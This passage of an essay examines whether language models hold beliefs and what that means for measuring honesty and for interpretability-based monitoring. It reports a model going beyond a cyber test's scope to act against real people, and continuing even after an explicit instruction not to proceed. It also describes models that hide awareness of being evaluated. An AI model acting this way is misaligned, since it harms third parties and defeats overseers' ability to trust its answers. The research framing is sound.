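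Showing that an AI system is not excluded from having beliefs falls well short of showing that it has them. A representationalist still has to find a state with the right content and show that it guides inference and action as a belief would. Results about one topic also don't transfer to another. A robot that perceives a bowl meets the individual reading's requirement for some perception, but this gives little evidence about whether it has beliefs about Aristotle.

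### Honesty needs a belief to compare with

Whether a model has beliefs matters for measuring honesty, because lying means asserting what one believes to be false. An honest speaker can be wrong, and a liar can tell the truth by accident:

| Model writes that the longest days are in | Model believes they are in | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | December | Yes | Yes |
| June | June | No | Yes |
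| June | December | No | No |
| December | June | Yes | No |

A test that only compares a model's statements with the facts measures accuracy. To measure honesty, a researcher also needs a way to determine what the model believes without relying on what it says.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, propose four standards for an internal state that could fill it:

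1. **Accuracy.** The state tracks the truth across many claims.
2. **Coherence.** If it marks "Stanley is in the southern hemisphere" as true, it marks the denial as false.
3. **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for geography, medicine and other subjects.
4. **Use.** The model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Some researchers have reported probes that can distinguish true statements from false ones. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods on negations of the statements used to train the probes, the probes did worse than chance. This would happen if a probe gave each negation the same label as the original statement. If it labelled 90% of the originals correctly, it would label only 10% of the negations correctly. Such a probe may have learned to recognise the kind of simple sentence that appears in an encyclopaedia. Goldstein and Levinstein report that,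 by standards like these, the evidence for beliefs in language models remains inconclusive.

Even a probe that handled negation might track whether a statement is true rather than whether the model believes it. Such a probe couldn't identify honest mistakes, where the model believes something false, so researchers also need to test the probe on the model's own errors.

Degrees of belief are no easier to measure. As Millière and Buckner explain, Keeling and Street (2025) argue that all three main methods are unreliable. A model's stated confidence depends partly on chance in how it generates text. The consistency of its answers over repeated trials depends on settings that users control. The third method uses the probabilities of tokens, which aren't probabilities of facts. Suppose a model is asked which month has the longest days, and it gives probabilities of 0.5 to "December", 0.3 to "Dec"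 and 0.2 to "The" as the first token. Its confidence in December could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, depending on how the answers that begin with "The" would continue. The model might also be imitating a writer who is less sure than it is.

A model below the threshold can't lie, but researchers can still use these measurements. A model might write "June" while the state that normally controls its answers about Stanley is set to December. That discrepancy is still worth detecting, because a user who trusts the answer will pack the wrong clothes.

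### When answers and conduct diverge

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

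In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. They either let a model continue the task or asked it directly about the people involved. Six of the seven models they compared often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. As the researchers added evidence that the person was real, Mythos 5's answers improved, but it still went ahead in every observed run, even after 16 additions to its notes. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to proceed, it still proceeded in three of 25 runs.

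The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. There are at least three explanations, which predict different internal states:

| Explanation | During the task | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model believed the person was real and went ahead anyway | "Real" | "Real" |
| Its belief changed with the setting | "Simulated" | "Real" |
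| It had two habits and no belief on the matter | No state that guides its conduct | Perhaps a state that guides only its answers |

Järviniemi and colleagues favour the explanation that the model engages in a form of motivated reasoning and wrongly concludes that its approach is acceptable. Mythos 5 often treated signs that someone used AI tools as evidence that the person was an AI, although a human who uses AI tools would leave the same signs. This fits the second explanation best. But models explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they went ahead, depending on the model, so their written reasoning often contained nothing about harm to interpret.

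Nobody in the simulation was real, so a model that recognised it as a simulation would have been right to think that its actions could hurt no one. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session produces a separate agent. If so, there is no contradiction, because the agent that answered the question wasn't the one that did the task. But the answer would then be useless as evidence of what the agent that did the task believed. On any theory of belief, a model's answer to a direct question predicted its conduct poorly here.

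### Putting internal activity into words

Reading what models write may become even less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that more of their thinking happens outside their written reasoning, and considers it more urgent as a result to improve, test and deploy techniques that monitor internal activity directly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that uses two copies of a model to describe its internal activity in ordinary language. The first copy turns a vector of internal activity into a description, and the second reconstructs the vector from that description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model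 "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

The training rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activity, but it doesn't directly reward accurate ones. The word "test" in a description might help the second copy rebuild the vector both when the model takes itself to be in a test and when the subject of tests has merely come up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, which makes it more likely that the model takes itself to be in a test. To justify "believed" in a representationalist's sense, they would also have to show that the state disappears when the model gets good evidence that the situation is real, and that changing the state changes what the model does.

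Monitoring a model's internal activity requires only an internal state that predicts the model's behavior better than its own answers do, even if the model has no literal beliefs.
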